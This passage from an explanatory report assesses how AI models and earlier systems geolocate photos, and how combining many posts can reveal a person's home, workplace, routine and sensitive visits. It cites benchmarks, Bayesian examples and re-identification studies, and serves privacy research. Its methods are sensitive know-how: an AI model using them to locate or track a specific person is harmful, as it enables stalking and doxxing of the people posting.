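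The score also counts in full any information an observer may already have. Greater London covers about 1,570 km², so someone who knows that a person lives there has about 16.5 bits before looking at any photo, slightly more than GPT-5's average. Only the last few bits, which separate one district or street from another, matter to that observer.

### Naming the city in a holiday photo

Models score much higher on easier tasks. In 2026, researchers at McAfee, which sells security software, tested two free models on 21,236 travel photos from public image collections and 102 unpublished ones from volunteers inside the company. Clubic's *90% du temps, une photo de vacances suffit à trahir votre position* reports that Alibaba's Qwen3 VL 30B was right for 91% of the photos and Google's Gemma3 27B for 87%. When a model got the city wrong, it still nearly always named the right country.

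The models only had to name the city and country, not an address. Knowing that Marta is in Lisbon might help a scammer write a convincing message about her hotel booking, the kind of fraud McAfee warns about, or help a burglar work out that her home is empty, but it wouldn't be enough to find her. Travel photos also tend to show the famous parts of famous cities, which may make them easier to locate. McAfee sells protection against online threats, so it has a commercial interest in an alarming result, though this doesn't make the result false.

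Grainge and colleagues tested a version of Gemma3 27B that named the right city for only 2.3% of photos across their four datasets and often gave no location at all. The gap between 2.3% and 87% must come largely from the photos and from how each team asked for and scored the answers, so neither number reflects only the model's ability.

McAfee's test does show that the task requires little equipment. Both models are free and ran on the testers' own computers, so an observer could use them without an account.

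### The models of late 2026

Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (September 2026) includes the largest recent test. The company tested its own models and some from other developers on 6,000 geotagged Flickr photos, balanced across continents, after removing images that nobody could locate. The models had no search or other tools.

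| Model | Median error | Within 1 km |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 km | 23.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 47 km | 23.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 181 km | 18.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 384 km | 9.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 385 km | 16.7% |

Old Flickr photos and their captions may have been in the models' training data, so Anthropic ran a second test with photos from after the models' training and found a similar pattern. Di Gisi, Fenza and colleagues note in *Benchmarking Multimodal LLMs on Closed-World Image Geolocation* that researchers rarely test models on images that appear in no public dataset.

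Anthropic attributes the large improvement from Opus to the Mythos models to better vision and better knowledge of the world. Mythos 5 correctly placed a photo of a pub called the Stags Head in Cape Town. Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 were both misled by a better-known pub of that name in New Zealand, and they settled on Wellington and Melbourne respectively. A photo of Marta's local pub might once have been fairly safe because a more famous pub had the same name, but this protection weakens as models learn about more places.

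The company concludes that the best models are approaching superhuman ability with outdoor photos, based on a comparison with the top GeoGuessr players (roughly one in 10,000), whose median error is 151 km. But those players were locating Street View scenes, while the models were locating Flickr photos. People take Flickr photos in places they find worth photographing, which probably makes them easier to locate than a random stretch of road. On the other hand, the players, unlike the models, could look around. In the championship rounds that Mao and colleagues used, people and models faced the same scenes, and the people did slightly better.

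For finding a person, how many photos a model places within 1 km (the last column of the table) matters more than its median error. Kimi K3's median error is twice that of Opus 5, but it placed nearly as many photos within 1 km. Kimi K3 is also an open-weight model, so anyone can download it and run it on sufficiently powerful hardware.

Postma and Ramalho tested the claim for Bellingcat in October with 52 photos that had never been online, many of them harder to locate than the 2025 photos. Anthropic's Opus and Fable models and Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best. The leading models placed more than half of the photos within 25 km, and several placed at least ten within 1 km. The results match Anthropic's quite well, although the photos were different. In both tests, the best models found the right neighbourhood for roughly a fifth to a quarter of photos and the right metropolitan area for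 about half.

GPT-4o's results in 2024 look almost the same, with up to 23.2% within 1 km. Each team chose its own photos, and Bellingcat deliberately made its set harder, so the similar results don't rule out improvement. The gap between Opus 5 and Mythos Preview is better evidence of progress because both models tried to locate the same 6,000 pictures.

GeoGuessr's scoring barely separates near misses, so Postma and Ramalho added a score that gives the same reward each time the error falls to a tenth, whether from 500 km to 50 km or from 5 km to 500 metres. No model came close to reliably finding the exact location. At best, a model narrowed down the area faster than a person could, but an investigator would still have to find the exact location.

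Models still perform unevenly in smaller tests. TechRadar's *ChatGPT claims it's much better at understanding photos now* compared GPT-6 with its successor, GPT-6.2, without letting either search the web. Both recognised the Portuguese town of Cascais from its patterned paving, but both said a rock arch in Biarritz, France, was in Portugal. GPT-6.2 scored 71.7% on OpenAI's own test of image understanding, up from GPT-6's 47.4%, but the reviewer found it no more useful for locating photos. Two pictures are limited evidence, but they suggest that a model can get better at understanding images in general without getting better at geolocation.

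The Chinese news site 澎湃新闻 (The Paper) tested six models and tools in November on ten pictures from its staff's phones, each from a different country. According to its report, *明查·实验室｜AI地理定位能力已超人类？* (2026), the free version of ChatGPT, running GPT-6, had a median error of 390 metres. It placed six photos within 1 km but missed three by more than 25 km. The free version of Gemini had a median error of 259 km. The testers ran each photo only once and warn that chance may have affected the results. Some of ChatGPT's precision may come from its ability to search the web, which the models in Anthropic's test lacked.

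The article also repeats a claim by GeoSeer, one of the commercial services in the test, that it places 67% of the Im2GPS3k photos within 1 km. This is hard to believe because Song and colleagues found that up to 35% of those photos are impossible to locate, so GeoSeer would have to place nearly all the others within 1 km. It is more likely that its system has already seen many of these old, public photos with their locations. GeoSeer also had the highest total on the ten new photos under GeoGuessr's scoring, but it was less precise than ChatGPT on most of them.

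Before the test, 澎湃新闻 had its fact-checkers rate how hard each photo would be to locate, from one to ten. They gave the easiest rating to a photo of a Los Angeles street with a readable bus stop sign and a landmark building. Gemini placed it in Japan, and the photo ranked only seventh when results from all six systems were combined. A photo from Spain, which the fact-checkers had rated five, had the best results, with all six systems placing it within 1 km. If professional fact-checkers can't predict which photos a model will locate easily, Marta can't count on her own judgement of which pictures are safe to post.

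## Why are several posts easier to locate than one?

If a model can place one photo in five within 1 km of where it was taken, and someone posts ten unrelated photos, there is an 89% chance that it will place at least one of them that accurately. An observer won't know which guess is right, but comparing the guesses helps, because wrong ones tend to scatter across the map while right ones for photos from the same town fall close together. Even a photo that no model could locate alone may fit one town slightly better than the rest, and these slight differences add up across several posts.

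### How weak evidence adds up

Suppose the observer knows that Marta lives in one of 1,000 districts and has no reason to prefer any of them. Each of her posts fits her true district ten times better than it fits any other. Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability when new evidence arrives, is simplest when written with odds:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the post if she lives there / probability of the post if she lives elsewhere)

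The odds that she lives in a district are the probability that she does divided by the probability that she doesn't. For her true district, the odds start at 1 to 999, and each post multiplies them by ten.

| Independent posts | Odds for the true district | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 999 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 10 to 999 | 1% |
| 2 | 100 to 999 | 9% |
| 3 | 1,000 to 999 | 50% |
| 4 | 10,000 to 999 | 91% |

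Picking one district out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits of information, and each of Marta's posts supplies 3.3. After two posts, the observer's guess would still be wrong ten times out of eleven. The fourth post reveals no more than the first, but it raises the probability of a correct guess from 50% to 91%. Marta could check each post before sharing it, judge correctly that it gives away very little, and still reveal her district within a week.

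The example assumes that no other district looks like Marta's. If nine others have the same stone houses, bins and steep streets, every post fits all ten equally well. After four posts, each of the ten has a probability of about 9.9%, and no number of similar posts can raise the probability of Marta's district above 10%. The observer then needs a different kind of clue, such as a shop name. A post can also make the correct district seem less likely. If Marta posts a photo from a friend's flat that fits her own district ten times worse than other districts, it cancels out one of the earlier posts.

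### Four photos of the same view

Multiplying by ten for each post is correct only if the posts are independent, meaning that for someone who already knew the district, one photo would give no hint of what the next one shows. Four photos from Marta's window are not independent, because after seeing the first, the observer expects the same rooftops and church tower in the second, whichever town the window is in.

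Suppose each repeat multiplies the odds by only 1.1, perhaps because a change in the light brings out one more detail. The four photos together then multiply the odds by about 13, and the probability of the true district is 1.3%. An observer who counted them as four separate pieces of evidence would multiply the odds by 10,000 and wrongly put the probability at 91%.

A photo of the tower from the other side of the town would add more. *Cross-View Image Set Geo-Localization* (Wu, Xia and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that uses this idea to match sets of street photos to satellite images. The system gives less weight to photos that resemble the rest of their set, so if most show buildings and trees and one shows a river, the river counts for more. The researchers used 480,000 street images from six cities, including London and Taipei, and report an improvement of over 22% on earlier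 methods.

In that test, the system could rely on all the photos in a set coming from the same small area. Someone looking at Marta's posts can't assume this. The one photo with a river may be the most useful clue to where she lives, or it may come from a weekend away, in which case giving it extra weight makes the estimate of her location worse.

Errors can also depend on one another. Many of the older models in Bellingcat's test placed the Noordwijk hotel in Scheveningen because of the Ferris wheel behind it. Ten photos of that wheel would probably have led to the same wrong town, and checking the answer with a second model would not have helped much, since several models made the same mistake.

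### What the time between photos adds

A photo of the sea could come from almost any coast. If the same person photographed the Acropolis two hours later, the first photo must have been taken within two hours' travel of Athens. In *Image Sequence Geolocation with Human Travel Priors*, Kalogerakis, Vesselova and colleagues (2009) use this example to introduce a system that locates a series of photos together.

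The time between two photos narrows down a location much more on a map of the world than on a map of a town. A driver averaging 100 km/h can reach anywhere within 100 km in an hour, an area about the size of Belgium. If Marta takes the picture of the church tower an hour before the one of the towpath, the observer can rule out most of the world's canals but none of those near her home.

The system uses a hidden Markov model. The places are hidden, and only the photos and the times between them are visible. "Markov" means that where a person goes next depends on where they are now and how much time passes, but not on how they got there. The model scores every possible route like this:

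P(L₁, …, L_N | photos, times) ∝ P(L₁) × p(I₁ | L₁) × ∏ₖ₌₂ᴺ [ P(Lₖ | Lₖ₋₁, Δtₖ) × p(Iₖ | Lₖ) ]

Here Lₖ is the place where the person took photo number k, Iₖ is the photo itself, and Δtₖ is the time since the previous photo. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". P(L₁) reflects how often people take photos at the starting place. Inside the brackets, the first term is the travel prior, the probability that someone gets from one place to the next in that time. The second is the image likelihood, which measures how well the photo fits the place. Because the formula multiplies these terms, a route gets a high score only if the journeys are plausible and the photos fit, and one impossible journey eliminates it.

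Kalogerakis and colleagues divided the world into 3,186 squares, each about 400 km across, and learned the travel prior from some 6 million geotagged Flickr photos. They counted how often a photo in one square came before a photo in another, for gaps ranging from minutes to weeks. The counts reflect habits that distance alone would not predict. For example, people in Paris are more likely to go to New York than to Iceland, although Iceland is nearer. Because some counts were very small, such as the 299 pairs of photos that started in Kansas and were 14 to 30 days apart, the researchers blended the counts with a general estimate of how far people travel in a given time.

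The system estimated the image likelihood by finding similar photos in the same collection and correcting for how many photos came from each place. Otherwise, London would have come up too often because 5% of the collection's photos came from there. The calculation ran through the series both forwards and backwards, so a later photo could change the estimate for an earlier one.

In one demonstration, a geolocation system analyzed three photos of Hawaii. Using each photo alone, it gave the correct map square a probability of 3% to 5% and located none of the photos correctly. When it assumed that all three came from the same square, the probability rose to 70%. Each photo resembled many places, but Hawaii was the best match for all three together.

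The other demonstration used a photo of the Acropolis and one from the island of Santorini, taken two hours and several hundred kilometres apart. The travel prior raised the probability of the right square for the Santorini photo from 9% to 60%. It also lowered the probability of Athens for the Acropolis photo from 81% to 66%, so a vague photo can make the location of a clear one slightly less certain.

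In the main test, the system tried to locate 4,117 photos by 20 Flickr users. It placed 58% of them within 400 km of where they were taken, compared with 15% when it treated each photo separately. Always answering "London" would have scored 3%. For three of the users, the system was right more than 95% of the time.

Photos that the system cannot locate alone still contribute a good deal when it considers several together. Kalogerakis and colleagues tested whether it was only recognising a few landmarks and assigning every other photo to the nearest one. They gave it the correct answer for every photo it could locate alone and removed all visual information from the others, and its score fell to 41%. When they instead removed the visual information from the easy photos and kept the hard ones, the system still placed 19% of all the photos correctly. This is probably the most important result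 for Marta, since it means that leaving landmarks out of her posts would protect her less than she might expect.

But a correct answer in this test doesn't identify a home or even a town, because a circle with a radius of 400 km covers about the area of Spain. Photos from one trip also tend to be located correctly or incorrectly together, which makes the effective sample size closer to 20 than to 4,117. The researchers excluded users with more than 300 photos in a single location, which probably removed many people who mostly photograph where they live. Combining photos can't help much if none of them contains usable evidence. Two of the users in the test had travelled to places such as Siberia and Zimbabwe, where the collection had almost no good matches for their photos.

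### Several photos within one city

In *Clues from the Beaten Path*, Chen and Grauman (2011) tried something similar inside Rome and New York. They divided each city into about 25 areas that tourists photograph. The areas averaged 0.5 km² in Rome and nearly 8 km² in New York, so the task was much closer to finding a person than the one with 400 km squares.

One system grouped photos that a tourist took close together in time into "bursts" and treated each burst as coming from one area. A close-up of a friend in the queue for the Statue of Liberty gives no hint of the location, but another photo from the same half hour may show the statue. The system also learned which sights people tend to visit one after another, such as Wall Street, the ferry and then the statue.

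Using bursts and routes together raised the share of photos placed in the right area from 15.9% with single photos to 27.8% in Rome, and from 23.0% to 31.4% in New York. Most of the gain in Rome came from bursts, which reached 26.2% without routes. In New York, bursts alone lowered the share to 20.6%, and results improved only when the system also used routes.

Chen and Grauman also tested a version that used the time between photos, as Kalogerakis and colleagues had. It scored 17.7% in Rome and 23.0% in New York, hardly better than locating each photo separately. They explain that nobody can travel 300 miles in half an hour, but a tourist can reach many parts of a city in that time.

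The system could still get every photo in a burst wrong if none of them was distinctive. It was also bound to mislabel some photos in the Rome bursts, however well it recognised the sights, because about a fifth of them came from a different area than the rest.

Marta often puts several pictures in one post, and an observer could reasonably treat them as a burst. The tourist routes would be less useful, because they don't show how a resident gets from her flat to the swimming pool. Her own earlier posts would be a much better guide.

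### Albums and unsorted uploads

PlaNet, the Google system that placed 3.6% of barely filtered Flickr photos within 1 km, did much better with albums. Weyand and colleagues collected 29.7 million public albums from Google+, a now-closed social network, and kept 6.2 million for testing. The test albums held 126 million photos, making this by far the largest test of its kind.

One study compared three ways of locating the photos in an album. The first located each photo separately. The second averaged the location probabilities over the whole album and gave every photo the same location. The third used a neural network that processes the photos in order and carries information forward from one to the next. The best version of this network went through the album twice and predicted locations only on the second pass, after it had processed every photo.

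| Method | Within 1 km | Within 25 km | Within 750 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each photo separately | 14.9% | 20.3% | 42.0% |
| Average over the album | 22.2% | 35.6% | 68.6% |
| Sequence model, one pass | 32.0% | 42.1% | 75.5% |
| Sequence model, two passes | 34.5% | 45.6% | 79.3% |

Averaging assigns all the photos in an album to one place, so it works well for a birthday party but badly for a road trip. The sequence model can assign them to different places. It tends to place an unclear photo near the last clear one unless there is strong evidence that the person has gone somewhere else. Longer albums usually gave better results than shorter ones.

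The owners of these albums had already sorted the photos, however. People usually make an album for one event or trip, so its photos belong together, while the photos in a social media account are more mixed. In *Multi-Modal Geolocation Estimation Using Deep Neural Networks*, Johns, Rounds and Henry (2017) tested whether using several photos together would still help without this sorting. They put Flickr users' photos in order of time and divided them into sets of 24, regardless of what the photos showed.

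The benefit of using several posts mostly disappeared. A basic model that located each photo separately placed 38.7% within 750 km of their true location, and the sequence model placed 42.4%. Posting time alone raised the figure from 38.7% to 40.1%, which accounts for more than a third of the gain. The hour of an upload gives some information about longitude because people in different time zones tend to post at different hours. Both the basic model and the sequence model placed 1.25% of photos within 1 km.

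A much simpler method, which averages over all of a user's photos and assigns them a single location, did slightly better at the 750 km scale, reaching 44.7%. This suggests that many users take most of their photos in one part of the world. Within 1 km, the method reached only 0.84%, worse than the basic model, as one would expect for people who move around.

The comparison by Johns and colleagues does not show that unsorted posts are safe. Their map had only 538 cells, so even a perfect model could have placed just 4.1% of the photos within 1 km, and the test could hardly have detected an improvement at street level. Their sequence model also received only the ten most likely cells for each photo, while PlaNet's received a much fuller description of the image.

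Timing may matter as well. Kalogerakis and colleagues had the intervals between when photos were taken, and Johns and colleagues had the upload times. If someone uploads a whole year of pictures in one evening, the upload order may give no information about how they travelled. Marta's account is probably somewhere in between, since she posts some pictures the day she takes them and others weeks later.

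### How one wrong fix spreads

Using clear photos to locate unclear ones can also spread a mistake. Weyand and colleagues point out that a photo of the Rialto Bridge may show the original in Venice or the replica in Las Vegas. Suppose Marta visits Las Vegas and posts the replica, followed by her hotel room, her breakfast and a swimming pool. If the system is confident that the bridge is in Venice, it will probably place all four photos there. The observer then has four locations that agree, but three of them depend entirely on the bridge photo.

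Bayes' rule shows how hard it is to correct for a misread photo. If the photo makes the wrong place 1,000 times more likely than the right one, it takes three ordinary posts, each favouring the right place by a factor of ten, to make the two places equally likely. Until then, the wrong place remains the best guess.

Errors can also spread to earlier photos. When PlaNet's sequence model went through an album twice, it often gave unclear photos at the beginning the album's last confident location, because the first pass had ended there. In the test by Kalogerakis and colleagues, the system correctly placed 79% of one traveller's 146 photos from South America but put the whole last leg of the trip in the United Kingdom.

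A travel prior can sometimes expose an error. If one photo seems to come from Venice and the next, an hour later, is clearly from Nevada, at least one of the locations must be wrong. This check depends on when the photos were taken, but social media usually displays when they were posted. If Marta posts a beach photo from August one day in November and a picture of her street the next, a system that treats those dates as when the photos were taken may place the beach closer to her town or wrongly infer that she travelled home between the two posts.

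The photo itself may show that it is old. *GTPred* (2026) tests whether models can estimate when someone took a photo as well as where, and notes that existing benchmarks largely overlook time. Leaves on the trees can show that a photo posted in January isn't new, but they can't show whether it was taken last summer or the summer before.

Accounts also mix the photos of several people. Marta may share a picture that her sister took in another city, or run an account with her partner. A hidden Markov model of this kind assumes a single traveller, so a shared account can look like one person making impossible journeys. When Kalogerakis and colleagues learned their travel prior, they removed users who seemed to cover 100 km in under 45 minutes. That is sensible when cleaning a database, but an observer interested in Marta's account has to decide which photos she took, and a mistake may lead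 them to her sister's home instead.

### Tests of current models

The systems from 2009 to 2017 that located tourists' photos, albums and uploads predate chatbots that can read images. They kept a probability for every part of the map, whereas a chatbot usually names one place and perhaps a few alternatives, so much of the weak evidence can get lost. In the Hawaii example, the top answer for each of the three photos was wrong, so a vote among them would have failed even though the full probabilities pointed to the right region. But a chatbot can explain which clues it used and consider several photos and their captions together.

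Researchers rarely test current models on several photos together. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, ran a small test of this kind while evaluating a way to protect images. They grouped photos from DoxBench, the collection Luo and colleagues took in California for their privacy test, into sets of three. GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.5 located each photo, and a newer OpenAI model combined the three results into one answer.

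| Model | Mean error, one photo | Mean error, three photos | Median error, one photo | Median error, three photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.3 km | 9.3 km | 5.3 km | 2.2 km |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16.9 km | 5.0 km | 3.1 km | 3.4 km |

The mean error fell by more than half for both models when they were given sets of photos instead of single photos. The median error fell for GPT-5 but rose slightly for Claude Opus 4.5, so the extra photos seem to have helped Claude Opus 4.5 avoid large errors without making its typical answer more precise. GPT-5 placed 33% of the sets within 1 km, up from 20% of single photos, while Claude Opus 4.5 rose only from 23% to 25%.

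These results are less reliable than they look, partly because the single photos and the sets were different samples, so some of the improvement may come from easier pictures. Wang and colleagues report using 50 sets, but the true number may have been smaller, because several of their percentages are not multiples of two, as they normally would be with 50 sets. One table in the paper also seems to swap the two models' results for single photos, which are the other way round in other tables. The mean error is lower for sets than for single photos whichever order is correct.

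The most awkward problem is that the paper gives the distance between the photos in a set as within 25 metres in one passage and within 25 km in another. If 25 metres is correct, the test shows what a model gains from three views of the same spot, and the extra views are quite likely to help. If 25 km is correct, the photos could come from opposite ends of a city, and it isn't clear what a single correct location for all three would mean.

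Other recent work supports the general idea but doesn't test the same thing. *Trajectory-aware Cross-view Geo-localization with Sequential Observations* (2026) used route descriptions written by a vision-language model. With a description of only the final view, the system ranked the right place among the top 1% of candidates in 10.6% of cases. An ordered list of the objects along the route raised this to 17.4%, and a full description of the route raised it to 22.3%. The order in which things appear therefore seems to help, although a continuous route gives much more of this information than Marta's occasional posts. *The Eye of Sherlock Holmes* (2025) uses collections of everyday photos to infer personal attributes such as health and psychological traits, not to follow someone's movements.

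There seems to be no published test of how accurately a current model can reconstruct a real person's movements from months of their posts. Such a test would need volunteers willing to share their accounts and their phones' location records. It would also have to include late posts, borrowed photos and pictures of food, because these distinguish a real account from three well-chosen photos of the same neighbourhood.

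## How do located posts reveal a home, a workplace and a routine?

If an observer has placed forty of Marta's posts on a map, any single point could be her home, her office or somewhere she once stopped for lunch. The observer can tell them apart by repetition, because people return to the same few places at typical hours for months or years.

Phone and Wi-Fi records show how few of these places most people have. *Measuring Large-Scale Social Networks with High Resolution* summarises a 34-week study of 90,000 phone users, most of whom had between 5 and 20 groups of related places. In *Tracking Human Mobility Using WiFi Signals*, a typical student's phone detected some 22,000 Wi-Fi routers, but the locations of about 20 routers per person were enough to locate the students 90% of the time, and four were enough for a few of them.

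The timing of posts helps an observer tell one anchor place from another. Marta posts from home early in the morning, late at night and at weekends, all year round, and from her office only during working hours. She may post more in a week from a holiday flat than in a month from home, but then those posts stop, so an observer with a year of her posts is less likely to mistake the flat for her home. A gym is easier to confuse with a workplace, because she may go there at fixed hours for years.

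Photos show the same pattern. In *They Know Where You Live!*, Jahanbakhsh, King and Shoja (2018) studied 31 Flickr users who had shared 21,219 geotagged photos. The users took far more photos near their home town than far away. The centre of each user's densest group of photos matched their stated home town with "low error" in 70% of cases. The paper doesn't give a distance for "low", and all 31 were friends of one user, so this is only a rough indication.

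### Homes and workplaces on Twitter

The most detailed evidence comes from geotagged tweets. Drakonakis, Ilia and colleagues (2019), in *Please Forget Where I Was Last Summer*, built a system called LPAuditor to show people what can be learned from their public location data. To establish where some users really lived and worked so they could test it, two researchers read the tweets of people who had written things like "I'm home" or "at work". They kept only the users whose locations they agreed on. After more than six weeks, they had identified the homes of 2,047 users and the workplaces of 390 of those.

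LPAuditor looked for homes and workplaces using only the coordinates and times of tweets, not their text. Its method assumed that people tweet from home on many weekends and at all sorts of hours, and from work during a regular shift, day or night, over many weeks. It found the homes of 92.5% of the 2,047 users and the workplaces of 55.6% of the 390 users.

| | Heaviest users of geotags | Users with 10 to 250 geotagged tweets |
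|---|---|---|
| Home found | 92.2% of 1,004 | 92.9% of 1,043 |
| Home found by picking the place with most tweets | 72.3% | 67.8% |
| Workplace found | 55.0% of 298 | 57.6% of 92 |
| Tweeted close to a sensitive venue | 93.4% | 49.5% |

The number of tweets made almost no difference to locating a user's home. Workplaces were harder to find because people tweeted much less from them. On average, 45% of a user's geotagged tweets came from home and only 8% from work. A regular café or gym can also look much like an office in the location data.

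Everyone in the test had tweeted from home and said so, which probably made them easier to locate than the average user. Drakonakis and colleagues therefore checked 100 other users by hand. LPAuditor had identified the right home for 89 of them, and the tweets were inconclusive for the other 11. For workplaces, it was right about 45 users and wrong about 30, with 25 undecided. The home results seem fairly reliable, but the workplace results do not.

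Located posts can also reveal old homes. Among the heaviest users of geotags, 286 of the 1,004 had two or three homes in their tweets, including student rooms, previous addresses and parents' houses. Someone using a long-running account to find Marta might go to a flat she left three years ago, where somebody else now lives.

Most of these users had never chosen to publish their exact position. Until April 2015, Twitter's apps attached precise coordinates even when the user had tagged only a city, and neither the apps nor the website displayed those coordinates. When new versions of the apps let people choose whether to include them, the number of tweets with coordinates fell by about 95%. Using only tweets posted at least four weeks after the change, LPAuditor could find just 7% of the homes it had found with the full data.

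So switching off precise location protected people very well against this kind of analysis. Marta has switched it off on her phone. Photo geolocation matters to her because it may recover some of the location information this removed.

### Visits to sensitive places

Drakonakis and colleagues also looked for tweets sent near places connected with health, religion, or sex and nightlife. They report that 71% of the 2,047 users had tweeted from such places, and that they could locate 27.5% of those users there with high confidence.

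The first figure is weaker than it sounds because it counts anyone who tweeted within 25 metres of a sensitive venue, including someone drinking coffee below a doctor's surgery. About four-fifths of the places were near health venues. The second figure covers 400 people whose tweets also contained words that fitted the venue. The researchers read those tweets and found that about one in five of these "high confidence" placements was wrong.

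When a post contains a vague remark, its text and coordinates together can reveal more than either would alone, and more than the person intended. One user complained about a doctor, and the coordinates pointed to the office of a mental health professional. Another complained about blood tests while at a rehabilitation centre.

Repeated visits are another clue. In the test group, 896 users (44%) had either stayed near a sensitive venue for some time or tweeted there on different days. Drakonakis and colleagues have less confidence in this method because it can't distinguish a patient from someone who often eats next door. But an insurer or an abusive relative may act on a mere suspicion, which can do just as much harm if it is wrong.

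### How few points single someone out

A trail can also distinguish one person from others. *Unique in the Crowd* (De Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues, 2013) examined 15 months of phone data from 1.5 million people, with locations recorded by the hour and as precisely as the network's antennas allowed. Four points, each a place and a time, were enough to single out 95% of the people.

Each point rules out most of the remaining candidates, as each post does in the Bayes example. If one person in 100 is in a given area at a given hour, four unrelated points would fit only one person in 100 million. Real points rule out fewer people because neighbours shop in the same streets and commute on the same trains.

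Making the data coarser helps only a little. De Montjoye and colleagues found that uniqueness falls roughly with the tenth root of the resolution, so making the data ten times coarser would reduce it by only about a fifth (10^−0.1 ≈ 0.79).

In *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021) estimated that four location points would single out 93% of 60 million people, although critics had objected that people would be much harder to single out in a larger crowd. The estimate comes from a model based on one million people. The minimum that Farzanehfar and colleagues could establish was only 22% with four points, but 87% with five.

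Pyrgelis, Kourtellis and colleagues (2018), in *There goes Wally*, studied one day of records from more than 30 million phone users. They found that three points singled out 80% of people and four singled out 95%, when times were known to within five minutes and places to within squares 200 metres wide. *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research* reports a lower share in Shenzhen, where four points singled out nearly 75% of people and further points never raised the share much above that.

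Pyrgelis and colleagues also tried wider squares, which are closer in size to the errors in photo geolocation. With squares 1 km wide, four points singled out 92% of people. With squares 25 km wide, the share fell to about a quarter of that, a steeper drop than the tenth-root rule gives, but ten points raised it to 64%. When the squares were 125 km wide and the times were also blurred to the hour, ten points singled out just 1%.

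Home and work locations are especially revealing together. *Mobile Network Data for Public Health* cites a finding that someone who already knew people's home and work addresses could identify up to 35% of a network's users from the two phone masts each user visited most.

But singling someone out just means that only one record in a database fits the known points, which helps only someone who has the database. A phone company has one, and a company that buys app data may too, but the observer looking at Marta's posts does not. The more realistic risk from public posts alone is that an observer links two accounts. If Marta also has an anonymous account, and its posts keep fitting the same places on the same days as the posts under her name, the match could reveal that the account is hers.

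### Do these results carry over to photos?

All these studies use locations that a device recorded. Locations that a model infers from photos differ in precision, timing and number.

The tweets that LPAuditor grouped as one home lay within about 60 metres of its centre, on average, but the best model in Anthropic's 2026 test had a median error of 37 km. An error that large would merge Marta's home, office and gym into one patch around her town. Averaging many estimates would shrink the patch only if the model didn't keep making the same mistake.

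Earlier studies with coarser data suggest that an observer with rough locations can still learn which town someone lives in, and perhaps which part of town. Drakonakis and colleagues describe one that used phone masts to locate people's homes, with a typical error of about 1.4 km. Another used check-ins on Foursquare, an app for sharing visits to places, and identified the right home city for about 78% of users.

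Timing is also less reliable, since people often post photos late. LPAuditor's whole approach depends on the hours and weekends when people post, so late posts could reduce its accuracy as much as the errors in distance.

The posts are also sparse. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2014) point out in *A Scalable Framework for Spatiotemporal Analysis of Location-based Social Media Data* that nobody can reliably reconstruct where a person went between posts. To map crowds, they assume each user stays put until the next post. If an observer assumed this about Marta, and she posted a photo from home on Monday and one from the pool on Thursday, the observer would conclude that she had stayed home for three days.

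Three posts a week would give about 150 in a year. If a model placed a fifth of them within 1 km, the observer would have about 30 fairly accurate locations, well within the range of 10 to 250 in which LPAuditor still found homes. But the observer couldn't tell which 30 were right. Photos taken at home are also harder to locate than those from busy streets, as Luo and colleagues found in California.

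A photo, however, can show directly that a place is a home, whereas LPAuditor had to infer this from coordinates and the hours of the posts. If the same kitchen appears in January, May and October, an observer can tell that it is probably Marta's before knowing where it is. Each new picture taken there is another chance to locate it, and one clear view of the church tower may be enough. Finding her home would reveal much more about her than the exact location of a beach she visited once.

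No study in this group measures how well these conclusions hold when the locations come from photos, so the last column below is a judgement based on the error distances reported so far.

| What an observer might conclude | Precision needed | Are photo-based fixes good enough? |
|---|---|---|
| The town or area where Marta lives | Tens of kilometres | Often, if months of posts agree |
| Her neighbourhood | About 1 km | Sometimes, if photos from home show the surroundings |
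| Her address | Tens of metres | Rarely, without readable text or an unmistakable view |
| Her workplace | One building | Rarely, though a badge or logo may name the employer |
| Her routine | The type of place and the time | Partly, since a picture of a pool needs no map, but posting times mislead |
| A visit to a clinic | About 25 metres in a city | Rarely, unless the photo or caption mentions it |
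| Her record in a phone database | About 1 km and an hour, right every time | Very unlikely from a few fixes |

The location precision needed to identify a sensitive visit depends on the town. A waiting-room photo and a location accurate to 10 km reveal little in a city with hundreds of medical practices, but may be enough to show that someone visited a fertility clinic in a small town that has only one.

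The phone results apply least well to geolocated photos because the locations in phone data are sometimes imprecise but never wrong. Pyrgelis and colleagues count a record as a match only if it fits every location, so a single wrong one rules out the right person. In Anthropic's test, the best model placed 23.7% of photos within 1 km of where they were taken. If its errors were independent, the chance of placing four photos in a row within 1 km would be about 0.3%. An observer could allow some mismatches, but then many more people would fit.

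### Testing AI on whole accounts

An AI agent can also use captions, signs and screenshots, and doesn't have to turn each photo into a point on a map first. *What Your Posts Reveal* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on entire accounts. The accounts were fictional, because publishing real people's posts with their home addresses would have exposed them. The researchers studied 318 real accounts on Instagram and Rednote, a Chinese lifestyle platform, to see how posts reveal personal information, then used AI to create 50 fictional users with 500 posts and 1,569 images.

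This collection, SopriBench, gives each user a hidden profile with 28 attributes, including home address, occupation, daily routine, pets, health and religion. Across all users, the posts leak 781 attributes, or nearly 16 per person, and 63.4% of these become visible only when someone combines several posts.

Peng and colleagues also built an agent called Argus, which keeps uncertain guesses and revisits them when later posts add evidence. In one case, a photo showed the name of a housing complex, but several cities had one with that name. A later photo included a notice about management fees and the name of a district. The district identified the city, and the fees suggested that the user lived there rather than just visiting. A simpler agent with the same tools found both clues but didn't connect them.

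The exposure score measures how much of the leaked information a system recovers:

exposure score = Σ(g × s) / Σs

For each leaked attribute, g runs from 0 for a wrong or missing answer to 1 for the most specific correct one, and s is the attribute's sensitivity, from 1 to 5. Suppose Marta's posts leak her address (s = 4) and her favourite food (s = 1). A system that gets the food right but finds only her town, where g = 0.5, scores (0.5 × 4 + 1 × 1) / 5 = 0.6. One that finds the exact address but misses the food scores 0.8.

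| Method | Text clues in one post | Clues spread across posts | All leaked attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads all the text but no images | 0.48 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Analyses each post separately, then merges the results | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Simpler agent with search and other tools | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
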